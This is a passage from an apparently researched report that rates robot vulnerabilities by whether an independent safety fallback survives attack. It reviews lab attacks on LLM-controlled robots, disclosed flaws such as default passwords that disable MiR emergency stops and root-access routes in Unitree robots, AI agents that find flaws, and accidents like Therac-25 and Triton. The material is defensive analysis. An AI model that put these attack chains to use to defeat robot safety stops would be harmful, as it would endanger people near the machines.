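| *ANNIE*, physical test | UR3 arm with a knife | None reported | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated robot arm | None tested | 2 |
| Son and colleagues | Two drones | Balance, on which the others depend; lost in one drone | 4 |
| Kerns and colleagues | Small helicopter | Safety pilot, who took over in time | 3 |
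| Cao and colleagues, 2019 and 2023 | Driving software | No separate brake tested | 3 |
| *AGENTSAFE* | Simulated household robot | None tested | 3 |
| UC Santa Cruz | Drones, cars and a small robotic car | None reported | 3 |
| Antipov, on BT6 | Unitree Go2 | Obstacle avoidance, with a command to disable it | 3 |
| Al Nahian and colleagues | UR5e arm with a toy knife | None reported | 3 |
| Quarta and colleagues | ABB arm | Separate emergency stop not tested | 3 |
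| Bonaci and colleagues | Raven II | Automatic stop, which the attack triggered | 3; 4 in surgery |
| Alemzadeh and colleagues | Raven II | Software safety check, which the attack evaded | 4 |

### Why a high success rate usually shows level 3

The harm-rate formula from functional safety needs one change to describe a single attack. The attack success rate $s$, measured without a fallback, replaces the yearly number of demands, while $p$ is still the fallback's probability of failure on demand and $c$ the chance that an uncaught movement injures someone:

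$$P(\text{injury} \mid \text{attack}) = s \times p \times c.$$

Most experiments measure only $s$. In *ANNIE*'s critical scenarios, for example, $s$ averages 0.72. Suppose that $c$ is 0.1 and that the arm has an independent protective stop that misses one movement in a thousand:

$$0.72 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.000072$$

That is one injury in about 14,000 attacks. If the attack also disables the stop, $p$ becomes 1 and the result is 0.072, or one injury in 14 attacks. The attack's success rate is 72% in both cases.

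Ranking flaws by success rate can therefore put them in the wrong order. An attack that works only 5% of the time but disables the stop whenever it works causes an injury in one attempt in 200, making it about 70 times as harmful as the first case despite its far lower success rate.

The gap exists because simulators usually reproduce what a model needs to choose its next action, namely the arm, the objects and the camera images. A protective stop often runs on separate hardware with its own sensors and wiring, which researchers studying a model have little reason to copy. In functional safety terms, they measure how often an attack creates a demand, while level 4 concerns what happens to the protective function when that demand occurs.

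An experiment that leaves out an independent fallback can still be realistic, because some robots have none worth reproducing, and for them $p$ is 1. In that case, the evidence for level 4 comes from examining the robot, and the success rate measures only how often an attacker can exploit this weakness.

### What a test of level 4 would need

In a level 4 experiment, the researchers would first name the fallback, publish its settings and show that it works in ordinary use, perhaps by moving a padded dummy hand into the arm's path and recording whether the arm stops in time. They would then launch the attack with the fallback still on and a dummy in place of a person.

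The main results would be the number of dangerous movements that required the fallback and the number it failed to stop in time. A late stop would count as a failure if the arm had already reached the dummy. The researchers should also trigger these movements at the worst moments, as an attacker would. After an attack on the fallback's own settings, they would also need to restart the system and check whether the protection returns.

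A few trials can show that an attack defeats a reliable fallback. If a protective stop normally misses one demand in a thousand, one miss in ten attacked runs would occur by chance in about 1% of such experiments, and two misses in about one experiment in 22,000.

It is harder to show that the stop still works under attack. The researchers would need 299 runs without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one demand in a hundred. Even then, the result would hold only for the attack they tried, because an attacker who learns how the stop works can change tactics.

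*ANNIE*'s physical test would need little extra equipment to reach this standard. The same ten trials could have shown whether the knife gets past the protection if distance monitoring had been switched on, a dummy had stood in for the person and the attack had responded live to the scene.

### Where researchers have looked

Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 records of defences, up to 15 August 2026. The attacks most often target cameras and other sensors, followed by the interfaces that turn a plan into actions. Most of the defences check or correct an action as the robot carries it out. Fewer records of either kind deal with long-term memory, middleware or communication between robots.

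The attack and defence totals are similar, but more of the attack records are directly relevant. Fifty of the 58 attack records deal directly with large models in a robot's control loop, compared with 36 of the 61 defence records. Another 22 defences come mainly from neighbouring fields such as autonomous driving. These may transfer well, but a defence that works for a car does not necessarily work for a robot arm in a kitchen.

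According to the survey, such counts measure research attention, not danger. A camera attack is cheap to test on a published model, while an attack on a safety controller may require an expensive machine and a manufacturer willing to share its wiring diagrams. The survey also deliberately excludes most conventional robot security. This matters for the threshold because the two clearest physical demonstrations of level 4, the falling drone and the jumping surgical arm, date from 2015 and 2016 and involved no large model.

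## Flaws found in robots on the market

Security researchers also examine robots already on the market and report the flaws to the makers. Their disclosures often show only that they can control the robot's computer, since that is usually enough to get a CVE number and a fix. Few researchers check whether the robot would still stop for a person. The provisional level 4 for robots that obey strangers therefore applies to many of these flaws, unless there is good reason to think the intruder cannot reach the fallback.

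### Leaked maps and cancelled accounts

Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) makes wheeled robots that carry goods around factories and warehouses. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw that let anyone connected to such a robot's network copy its stored data, including maps of the building. The interface that other programs use to query the robot derived its access codes from a publicly known default password. Copying this data does not change how the robot moves, so the flaw is level 1.

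The flaw's official score is 7.1, or "high", but it depends on two debatable choices. The assessor recorded a small loss of integrity, although the description mentions only copying. Without that loss, the score would be 6.5, or "medium". The assessor also assumed that the attacker needs a basic login, which lowers the score even though the default password is public. With the integrity loss kept and no login required, the score would be 8.2.

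*Beyond Model Jailbreak*, published in December 2025, reports ten flaws in the Unitree Go2, which fall at several severity levels. The robot leaked the owner's Wi-Fi password during wireless set-up. This is level 1 if the password gives no access to anything that controls the robot. Weak checks in Unitree's cloud service allowed an outsider to cancel the owner's registration, which is level 2 because the owner loses the use of a robot that is harmless when idle. The same weakness could let an outsider hijack the account, which is a higher level if the hijacker can drive the robot.

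Other flaws in the set involve forged commands and unprotected development ports. Someone with physical access to the robot could use the ports to copy and replace its built-in software. Both get a provisional level 4, since replacement software might remove any protection in the original. Only one item in the paper's summary involves the language model, whose safety rules worked less consistently in some languages than in others. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* concludes that the main dangers come from the infrastructure around the model, which is useful to know given how much attention jailbreaks receive.

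### Strangers at the controls

Each Shark robot vacuum carried a digital certificate that identified it to the company's cloud service. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that these certificates granted far too much permission, so anyone who took one from a vacuum could use it to command others in the same cloud region. A researcher known as tokay0 tested this on their own two vacuums. They gained remote control of the second one and, on models with the necessary hardware, access to its live camera, map of the home and Wi-Fi password.

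The researcher also monitored one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of the vacuums sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. Being visible on the network does not mean these vacuums were hacked, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed its cloud service by 20 July 2026, and owners did not have to install anything.

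The Shark flaw is level 3 if the bumper and stair sensors act directly on the motors, and level 4 if a remote command can switch the sensors off, although a machine this light would still be unlikely to injure anyone. The published account does not establish which is true, so the strict rating is a provisional 4. That seems high for a vacuum cleaner, and SharkNinja could settle the question by disclosing how the sensors are wired.

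A clearer case of level 3 is the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics and used by armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the control app. One of them, CVE-2026-12990, lets an intruder with a modified app join an active session, watch the video and partly control the robot. The real operator stays connected and may not notice.

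The operator can therefore still take over, which is the fallback that level 3 requires. But this only works if the operator is watching and the danger develops slowly enough. A four-legged robot can fall faster than anyone can react, so the flaw rises to level 4 wherever a fall could hurt someone.

CVE-2026-12989 requires no active session. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, watch the cameras, steer the robot, change its position sensors and lidar, and send the emergency stop. On level ground, an unwanted emergency stop is level 2. Unauthorized steering is more serious, and access to the sensors could affect any protective function that relies on them, so the flaw is provisionally level 4. INCIBE reported no fix for any of the three flaws.

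The Vision 60 had similar problems before. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) describes a control link with no encryption and no check on who was sending commands, which allowed "unauthorised full control of the robot". INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, from the same batch of disclosures, adds that the robot accepted any device plugged into the sockets on its body. An attacker who had physical access once could leave a wireless access point behind and later connect to the robot's network remotely.

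### Root access in Unitree's robots

Unitree's robots have had more public scrutiny than most. A Bluetooth flaw shared by its humanoids and robot dogs, named UniPwn, became public in September 2025. An attacker can exploit the feature that connects a new robot to its owner's Wi-Fi to gain root access, meaning unrestricted control of the operating system. INCIBE lists the affected software as versions up to 1.4.4 for the G1 and H1 humanoids, and up to 1.1.8 for the Go2 and B2 robot dogs. Austin Hackers Anonymous, the group that submitted the original CVE record, later amended it to explain why such different machines had the same flaw. According to the amended record, the software of all Unitree models derives from one codebase, MIT Cheetah (NVD, 2025).

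*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, February 2026) describes two more routes to root access on the Go2, which Laflamme found with a fellow researcher. The first, CVE-2026-27509, began in the robot's middleware, which accepted programs from the network without checking the sender. The researchers discovered it two days after the robot arrived. It helped that they could install an older version of the software and use UniPwn to study the robot from the inside.

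When Unitree asked the researchers to repeat the attack on newer software, it failed because that version hid the messages the attack relied on. The vulnerable code was still there, and the researchers reached it the same day through the owner's phone app, which stored a list of ready-made movements that an attacker could alter. This became CVE-2026-27510. The episode is a good reason to be sceptical when a demonstration stops working, since the underlying flaw may remain.

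Unitree released fixes in version 1.1.13 on 24 February, about four months after the first report. The researchers did not retest all of them. Laflamme expects the first flaw to remain in the education edition, where it is partly a feature because buyers need to program the robot freely. Owners can reduce the risk by keeping the robot on a separate network, but this does not change the flaw's severity.

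In both demonstrations, the intruder's program ran when someone pressed a combination of buttons on the handheld controller. This trigger let the attack survive a restart. It could also affect the fallback, because a person may use the same controller to stop the robot. If an intruder can change what the stop button does, the flaw is level 4. The demonstrations used an ordinary button combination, so the level remains provisional.

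The August 2026 disclosures concern the G1 EDU, the education edition of Unitree's humanoid. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes an attack from the same network that chains three weaknesses to gain root access. An attack using a second flaw, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth. Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot, and an attacker could use the key to reach a fault in the Wi-Fi set-up program. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that both attacks reach the computer that controls the robot's walking.

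Laflamme, who found these flaws too, called the Bluetooth attack "wormable", because one hacked G1 could infect another within range. The test used two robots in one room, so it shows that one robot can infect another but gives little evidence of how far an infection would spread. Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, which blocks the attack as demonstrated. Someone who had already obtained a robot's key, or whose own account is registered to the robot, could still use the same route. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, is said to block the whole chain, although Laflamme had not checked it.

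#### What root access reaches

The severity of root access depends on the robot's design. The MiR robots have a separate safety controller with its own password. An intruder with root access to the main computer could send the robot towards someone, but the safety controller would stop it unless the intruder also had that password. The separate controller would therefore keep the flaw at level 3.

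A humanoid lacks this separation if it receives the stop command on the same computer that keeps it balanced, as the G1 in the Siemens work cell does. If the August attacks reach that computer, the intruder controls both the robot's movement and its ability to stop safely, so the design alone justifies level 4. In a crowded place the flaw would be level 5, because nothing else separates the robot from the people around it.

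That argument is based on the robot's design, not on an observed failure. Nobody involved in the August disclosures reported pressing the stop button while an intruder's program was running. Researchers could easily add this test to a disclosure, with the robot hanging from a support frame so that it can't fall on anyone. If the robot keeps moving, the flaw is level 4. It may be level 4 even if the robot stops normally, because a cleverer program could interfere.

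LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source library for robot learning, has the same issue at a different entry point. Its policy server runs the model on a separate computer and sends the robot its next actions. CVE-2026-25874 is a flaw in that server, and whoever controls the server can choose the robot's physical actions. The flaw has no single severity level because people use the library with many kinds of robot. It may be level 3 on a small desktop arm with weak motors, but it would be level 4 or 5 on a strong arm with no independent stop.

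### Flaws in the fallback itself

Two product flaws can be rated level 4 from their published descriptions, without a provisional rule. The first is CVE-2026-12991 in the Vision 60. The robot and its control station do not verify each other's messages, so an attacker on the local network can cut off the operator, take over the robot and keep the operator from regaining control. The flaw therefore removes the fallback of human takeover. A stop button on the robot's body might help, but somebody would have to walk up to a moving machine to press it.

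The safety controller on robots from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) has a default password (CVE-2020-10276) that lets an intruder disable the emergency stop by loading a different program. According to INCIBE's entry on the flaw, the intruder could also change the settings of the robot's laser scanner. The company's advisory, *PSA-007* (2021), confirms that the emergency stop can be disabled and lists every MiR model as affected.

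To fix the flaw, the company gave each robot shipped from June 2020 onwards a unique password, supplied on a printed sheet. Owners of older robots have to change the password themselves. The advisory came out in May 2021, eleven months after the public CVE entry, and protection for the older robots still depends on each owner having read it.

An intruder first needs access to the robot's internal network. For this step, the company points to another flaw, which GCVE's *CVE-2020-10269* (2020) lists as passwords built into the robots' wireless access points. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) records that the robots also exposed their middleware to every connected network, including poorly secured wireless ones. Someone who can send messages through the middleware can probably move the robot.

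Together, these flaws could let a single intruder get past every barrier. The built-in password gives access to the network, the middleware gives control of the robot's movement, and the default password lets the intruder disable the stop function that should catch a hazardous movement. In a warehouse where people walk among the robots, this chain is level 5. It is credible but has not been demonstrated, as none of these entries records an injury or a test with a dummy.

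Rating flaws one at a time can also hide the danger of a chain like this one. The wireless password looks like an ordinary network problem, and the exposed middleware would be level 3 as long as the safety controller works. Mobile Industrial Robots warns that CVE-2020-10276 is "especially critical" in combination with the wireless flaw, but a reader who sorts CVE entries by score would not see that connection.

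### Official scores against levels

The table covers the flaws above that have an official score or severity band.

| Flaw | Entry point | Official score | Fix | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiR map leak, CVE-2020-10274 | Data interface | 7.1 (version 3.1) | None listed in the entry | 1 |
| Vision 60, hidden second session, CVE-2026-12990 | Control app | 7.7 (version 4.0) | None reported | 3 if the operator can react in time |
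| UniPwn, CVE-2025-35027 | Bluetooth set-up | 7.3 (version 3) | Entry lists only older software as affected | Provisional 4 |
| G1 EDU, CVE-2026-76639 | Local network | 8.7 (version 4.0), 8.8 (version 3) | Version 1.5.5.0, unconfirmed | Provisional 4; 5 in a crowd if balance is lost |
| Vision 60, open control page, CVE-2026-12989 | Internal Wi-Fi | 8.7 (version 4.0) | None reported | Provisional 4 |
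| Vision 60, forged commands, CVE-2025-41108 | Control link | Critical (version 4.0) | None listed in the entry | Provisional 4 |
| Vision 60, operator locked out, CVE-2026-12991 | Control link | 8.7 (version 4.0) | None reported | 4 |
| MiR safety controller, CVE-2020-10276 | Internal network | 9.8 (version 3), 7.5 (version 2) | Unique passwords; owners must update older robots | 4; 5 as part of the chain |

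The scores rank these flaws more sensibly than the invented examples in the discussion of CVSS suggest, with the map leak lowest and the safety controller highest. But the safety controller's 9.8 has little to do with its function. In version 3.1, any computer that a stranger can easily and completely take over across a network normally scores 9.8, including a mail server with the same default password.

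UniPwn is the worst mismatch. It gives a stranger root access to a humanoid but scores 7.3, only 0.2 points above a flaw that leaks a floor plan. The later G1 flaw also gives a nearby attacker root access, and it scores 8.8 under the same version of CVSS. The formula gives that same score to an easy attack at close range that needs no login or action by the victim and causes a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Whoever scored UniPwn must have judged at least one of these factors less severe. A company that immediately repairs only flaws scoring above 8 would have fixed the G1 flaw at once and left UniPwn for later.

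The Vision 60 flaw that locks the operator out scores one point higher than the hidden-session flaw, which leaves the operator connected. That order is sensible, but the gap comes entirely from attack complexity, which INCIBE rates as high for the hidden session and low for the lock-out. Its published ratings assign the same damage to both. The lock-out also has exactly the same ratings as the open control page. INCIBE didn't use the optional Safety metric of CVSS 4.0 for any of the three flaws.

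### AI tools that look for flaws

Finding flaws like these used to require someone who understood both robots and computer security. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the work an AI agent could do. They gave their agent, CAI, only a product's name. It looked for network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and built working attacks where possible. A human operator guided it and stepped in when a test might affect the maker's cloud service.

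Researchers report 38 flaws in three consumer robots and rate 30 of them high or critical. They assigned these CVSS scores themselves, so the scores are not comparable with the official ones in the table above.

| Robot | Flaws | What an outsider could do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 9 | Gain root access, read location data and maps, send commands to 267 connected mowers | Provisional 4 |
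| Hypershell powered exoskeleton | 12 | Send motor commands over Bluetooth, read owners' data | Provisional 4 |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | Drive it and control its motors over Bluetooth | 3 with a safety rope; 5 above people without one |

All the lawnmowers shared one password for the cloud service. The team confirmed that it could publish commands to any mower in the fleet, but the case study reports no test of the blade or the mechanism that stops it when someone lifts the machine. Such a test would determine whether the flaw is level 3 or level 4. The privacy damage is easier to judge because the mower sent its location every 30 seconds and stored 456 megabytes of 3D maps of the owner's property.

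An exoskeleton straps to the wearer's legs and helps them walk, so the wearer cannot step away from a dangerous movement. Anyone within Bluetooth range could connect to one model the researchers examined, and its software contained 177 commands, some of which control the motors. From reading the code, the researchers suspect that a certain value could reverse a motor setting, but they did not confirm this with a working attack, so it is not a demonstrated path to injury.

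The window-cleaning robot holds on by suction. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that an attacker up to about 70 metres away could switch the suction off while the robot is on the glass. They validated motor commands but do not describe dropping a robot. An attached safety rope would catch it, and an attacker could not release the rope wirelessly. Without a rope, the flaw would be level 5 if the robot were above a busy pavement. An emergency stop would make matters worse because stopping the motor cuts the suction.

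The paper overstates its evidence that AI has transformed this work, though the claim is plausible. The abstract says that finding these flaws would previously have taken months, but an independent human team assessed the exoskeleton with similar results in about five hours. The paper's own comparison puts the AI-led assessments at three to five times faster, based on approximate times, without controlled measurement. Several of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which builds the tool.

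The more important change may be that more people can now find such flaws. The security company IOActive, which found nearly 50 robot flaws in 2017, recalls that the expertise required was then a thin barrier and argues that AI has since removed it (IOActive, 2026). This opinion is not independent, because one of the company's researchers contributed to the CAI study, but it is consistent with the trend in ordinary software. In December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that Anthropic's Claude models had found 11 of 21 known past bugs in a body of code without hints, along with many new ones.

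An AI agent can find an unprotected Bluetooth connection from a laptop, but checking whether the robot still stops for a person requires a physical trial. As AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, the number of provisional ratings on the five-level scale is therefore likely to grow faster than the number of settled ones, unless makers publish how their fallbacks work.

### Counting robot flaws

Two public databases try to count flaws in robots. Alias Robotics launched the older one, the Robot Vulnerability Database, in 2019. The company's *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* reported more than 280 flaws and 236 weaknesses in ROS 2, a widely used robot middleware. The database deliberately records weaknesses as well as vulnerabilities. A weakness is a mistake that might become exploitable, so a count of weaknesses will be larger than a count of exploitable flaws.

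The 2020 MiR entries came through this database, and Alias Robotics assigned their CVE numbers. The company seems to have become less active as a source of official entries. In autumn 2026, GCVE listed no new CVE records from Alias for the previous 180 days, though the company was still publishing research on robot flaws.

The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a newer database on 2 December 2026. It covers robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The first analysis uses data up to 16 November, and Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the main results:

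| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Attack requires touching the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robot flaw usable over a network, with no login or action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaw with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaw with potentially serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

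The 229 records missing from the first two rows presumably describe flaws that require an attacker to already have access to the robot's computer. Physical attacks may also be rarer in the database than in practice. Anyone can walk up to a delivery robot on a pavement, but researchers get more attention for publishing a remote takeover than for publishing a flaw exploited through a socket under a panel.

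About half of the robot flaws have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. The true share for robots may be higher, because some of the other flaws may have fixes that nobody has verified, as with the latest G1 software. But even when a fix is available, many machines can go without it. MiR solved its password problem for new robots in 2020, but an older robot whose owner missed the advisory is as exposed as before.

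The totals in the two databases mostly reflect what each group chose to include, so they are not evidence that robot flaws have quadrupled since 2019. Most of the 1,134 records in the newer database concern drones or AI software. The 255 specific to robots are fewer than the 280 or so in the launch post of the older database, which used a broader definition.

The entries in both databases also depend on which robots researchers can afford. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* chose the Go2 partly because it is cheap and widely available, and Laflamme and a colleague pooled their own money to buy one. Unitree's long list of disclosures is therefore weak evidence that its robots are less secure than those of a competitor whose machines cost ten times as much. Reporting flaws to Unitree has also become easier. The company opened a security response centre in November 2025, and Laflamme praises the speed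 of its replies.

The security company VicOne helped to build the new database. It has close ties to the community, as CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, names the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 as organisers of the Robotic Hacking Village. VicOne sells security for robots and other physical AI, so it has a commercial interest in showing that robots are dangerous. The figures need not be rejected for that reason, since other people can check many of them against public CVE entries. VicOne's interest matters more for the count of 81 flaws with potentially serious safety effects, which depends on judgement.

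The group stresses that the 81 are its own assessment and not a count of proven attacks. The total also cannot be read as the number of flaws at levels 4 and 5, because judging that a flaw could have serious effects is different from finding that the fallback would fail. A takeover of a strong factory arm could reasonably appear among the 81 even if a separate protective stop would contain it, which would make it level 3. A flaw that quietly disables a protective stop, on the other hand, might look harmless to someone who reads only that it changes a setting.

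To make it comparable, the group would have to record what the fallback is for each flaw, whether the intruder can reach the fallback and whether anyone has tested it. VicOne (2026) has released a free robot simulator extension that could help with part of this by letting developers introduce an attack and see whether their robot leaves its operating limits. As with the laboratory simulations, testing the protective stop would also require a faithful model of the stop.

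If the 81 potentially dangerous flaws are fixed as often as robot flaws in general, about 41 of them have no confirmed fix. The true number could be anywhere from none to all 81. Publishing whether each flaw is potentially dangerous and whether it has a confirmed fix would let readers count them instead of estimating.

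## Accidents in which a safety fallback failed or was missing

Security researchers have seldom tested whether a hacked robot would still stop for a person. Accident investigators have more evidence on fallbacks because they examine machines that needed them. If the threshold between levels 3 and 4 is in the right place, similar errors should do far more harm where the fallback was missing or broken than where it worked.

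Most of these events were faults, not attacks, so only part of the evidence applies to security. A fallback that cannot catch an accidental error also cannot catch the same error when an attacker causes it. But accidents are poor evidence of how often an attacker would create the hazard, and they may make fallbacks look more reliable than they would be against someone who can choose when to attack or disable the fallbacks first.

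### Two radiation machines with the same bug

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the Therac-20 and Therac-25, two computer-controlled accelerators used in the 1980s to treat tumours with electrons or X-rays. The machines shared some software, but the Therac-20 also had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if the machine was set up wrongly. The Canadian manufacturer AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

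*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and government files. Eleven Therac-25s were installed, and they gave six patients massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The best-documented cases happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software had already started setting up the machine and missed part of the correction. One part of the program positioned the equipment for electrons while another kept the settings for X-rays, and apparently nothing checked that the two matched.

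The operator turned on the beam. The machine shut down, displayed "Malfunction 54" and reported a dose far below the one she had ordered. It often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. She could not tell that the patient was hurt, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died five months later, and a second patient died after the same sequence of events occurred in April.

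Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then looked for the bug in a Therac-20. Fuses and breakers on that machine tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of correcting entries triggered the same bug that had killed two people in Tyler on the Therac-25. It was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. If an outsider could trigger the bug, it would be level 3 on the Therac-20 and level 5 on the Therac-25.

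The machines also differed in other ways, including accelerator design, and Borger's finding covers only the bug behind the Tyler deaths. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body investigated the accidents, so information about the software's development is incomplete. Still, the comparison is strong because Leveson and Turner identify the circuits that kept the Therac-20's beam off.

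The Therac-25 had an interlock that shut off the beam after about 0.3 seconds, but by then the patient had received the overdose. An assessor who asked only whether the machine had an automatic shut-off would have missed that it acted too late.

AECL's safety figures were also unreliable. In its 1983 analysis, the company excluded residual programming errors and gave no justification for putting the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it modified the machines and claimed the changes made them at least 100,000 times safer. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim to explain why its staff had not suspected an overdose when a patient developed striped burns.

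AECL added hardware safeguards to the Therac-25 after a 1987 recall. Three decades later, Leveson warns in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. The emergency stop on the MiR robots has this weakness.

### Three barriers that did not stop a test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving software was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the following sequence of events.

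| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle outside the car's path | None; the car is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle outside the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around it |
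| 1.2 | A bicycle fully in the car's path | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it failed to predict that Herzberg was walking into the car's lane. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

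Three barriers could still have helped. The first was the software's emergency braking. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if hard braking could prevent the collision entirely. If hard braking could only soften the impact, the car slowed gradually.

The car covered about 22.3 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. If it had immediately braked at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, its speed at impact would have been

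$$v = \sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22.3} \approx 7.8 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 17 mph. However, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. With that limit, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph even without the delay, so removing the delay alone would have achieved little.

The second barrier was Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber had deactivated. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

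The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking down towards her phone from six seconds before impact until one second before. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video, and that less than five months before the crash Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one. The software did not alert her when it began suppressing the brakes. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

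She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Many of the glances were short, so this is not the probability that she would miss a hazard, but a person who looks away this often is unlikely to meet even the 10% limit of SIL 1. The NTSB calls the underlying problem automation complacency, in which people stop paying close attention to a system they rarely have to intervene in.

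The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. This emphasis on a failed fallback fits the threshold, but better driving software could also have prevented the death. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available again.

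Drivers are still the fallback in many cars on sale. In March 2026, the NTSB met to consider two fatal crashes in which a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit another vehicle from behind.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

The threshold is harder to apply to the Cruise collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 because the robotaxi had working fallbacks. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi began braking a quarter of a second before impact, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after impact, with her underneath.

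If the car had stayed where it stopped, its emergency braking would have limited the injury. But just before impact, the lidar sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the collision detection system concluded that she had hit the side of the car. The software was designed to pull the car over after a side impact, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

The car did not need to pull over because it was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept it from recognising this. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, it set off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected while the car was already moving, too late to prevent the manoeuvre.

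A separate protective function brought the car to rest 8.8 seconds after impact. The trapped pedestrian caused one wheel to turn differently from the others, and the software treated this as a sign that the car could not move properly. Without this function, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

Exponent argues that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact, but Koopman emphasises that the robotaxi could have avoided it by braking as soon as the pedestrian landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. They agree about the dragging, since Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would not have continued without checking what the car had hit.

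Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The car misread the situation and pulled over when it should not have. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents similarly stem from requirements that omit or mishandle certain situations, rather than from coding errors.

Koopman adds that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, is only a stable stop, and that trying to reach it can be more dangerous than staying put. Koopman argues the car should have needed permission from remote staff before moving again.

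The defect had also been hard to notice in normal driving because the pullover logic mattered only after a collision. By Cruise's count, the accident was its first with a pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

### An attack on a plant's safety controllers

The Triton attack, the only deliberate one among these cases, targeted a safety fallback. Attackers used the Triton malware in June and August 2017 against a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. They entered through the office network, moved into the control network and then reached the safety controllers, which are designed to shut the plant down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports these details and attributes the attack to a Russian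 government research institute.

The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the indictment of one of the institute's programmers. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal, which would have made the fallback's failure latent.

The malware caused a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down twice. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that investigators from the security company FireEye traced the shutdown to the application code in redundant parts of the controllers. The FBI blames bugs in the malware. Nobody was reported hurt, and the investigation of the shutdown exposed the attackers.

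The flaw is level 4 because the attackers could remove the fallback, but something else still had to go wrong before anyone was hurt. According to the FBI, they had complete remote control of the safety system and could have caused deaths if the plant had entered an unsafe state. The controllers did stop the plant when something was wrong, which was a success for the fallback, but that is a poor basis for rating the flaw because a version of Triton without the bugs might have stayed hidden.

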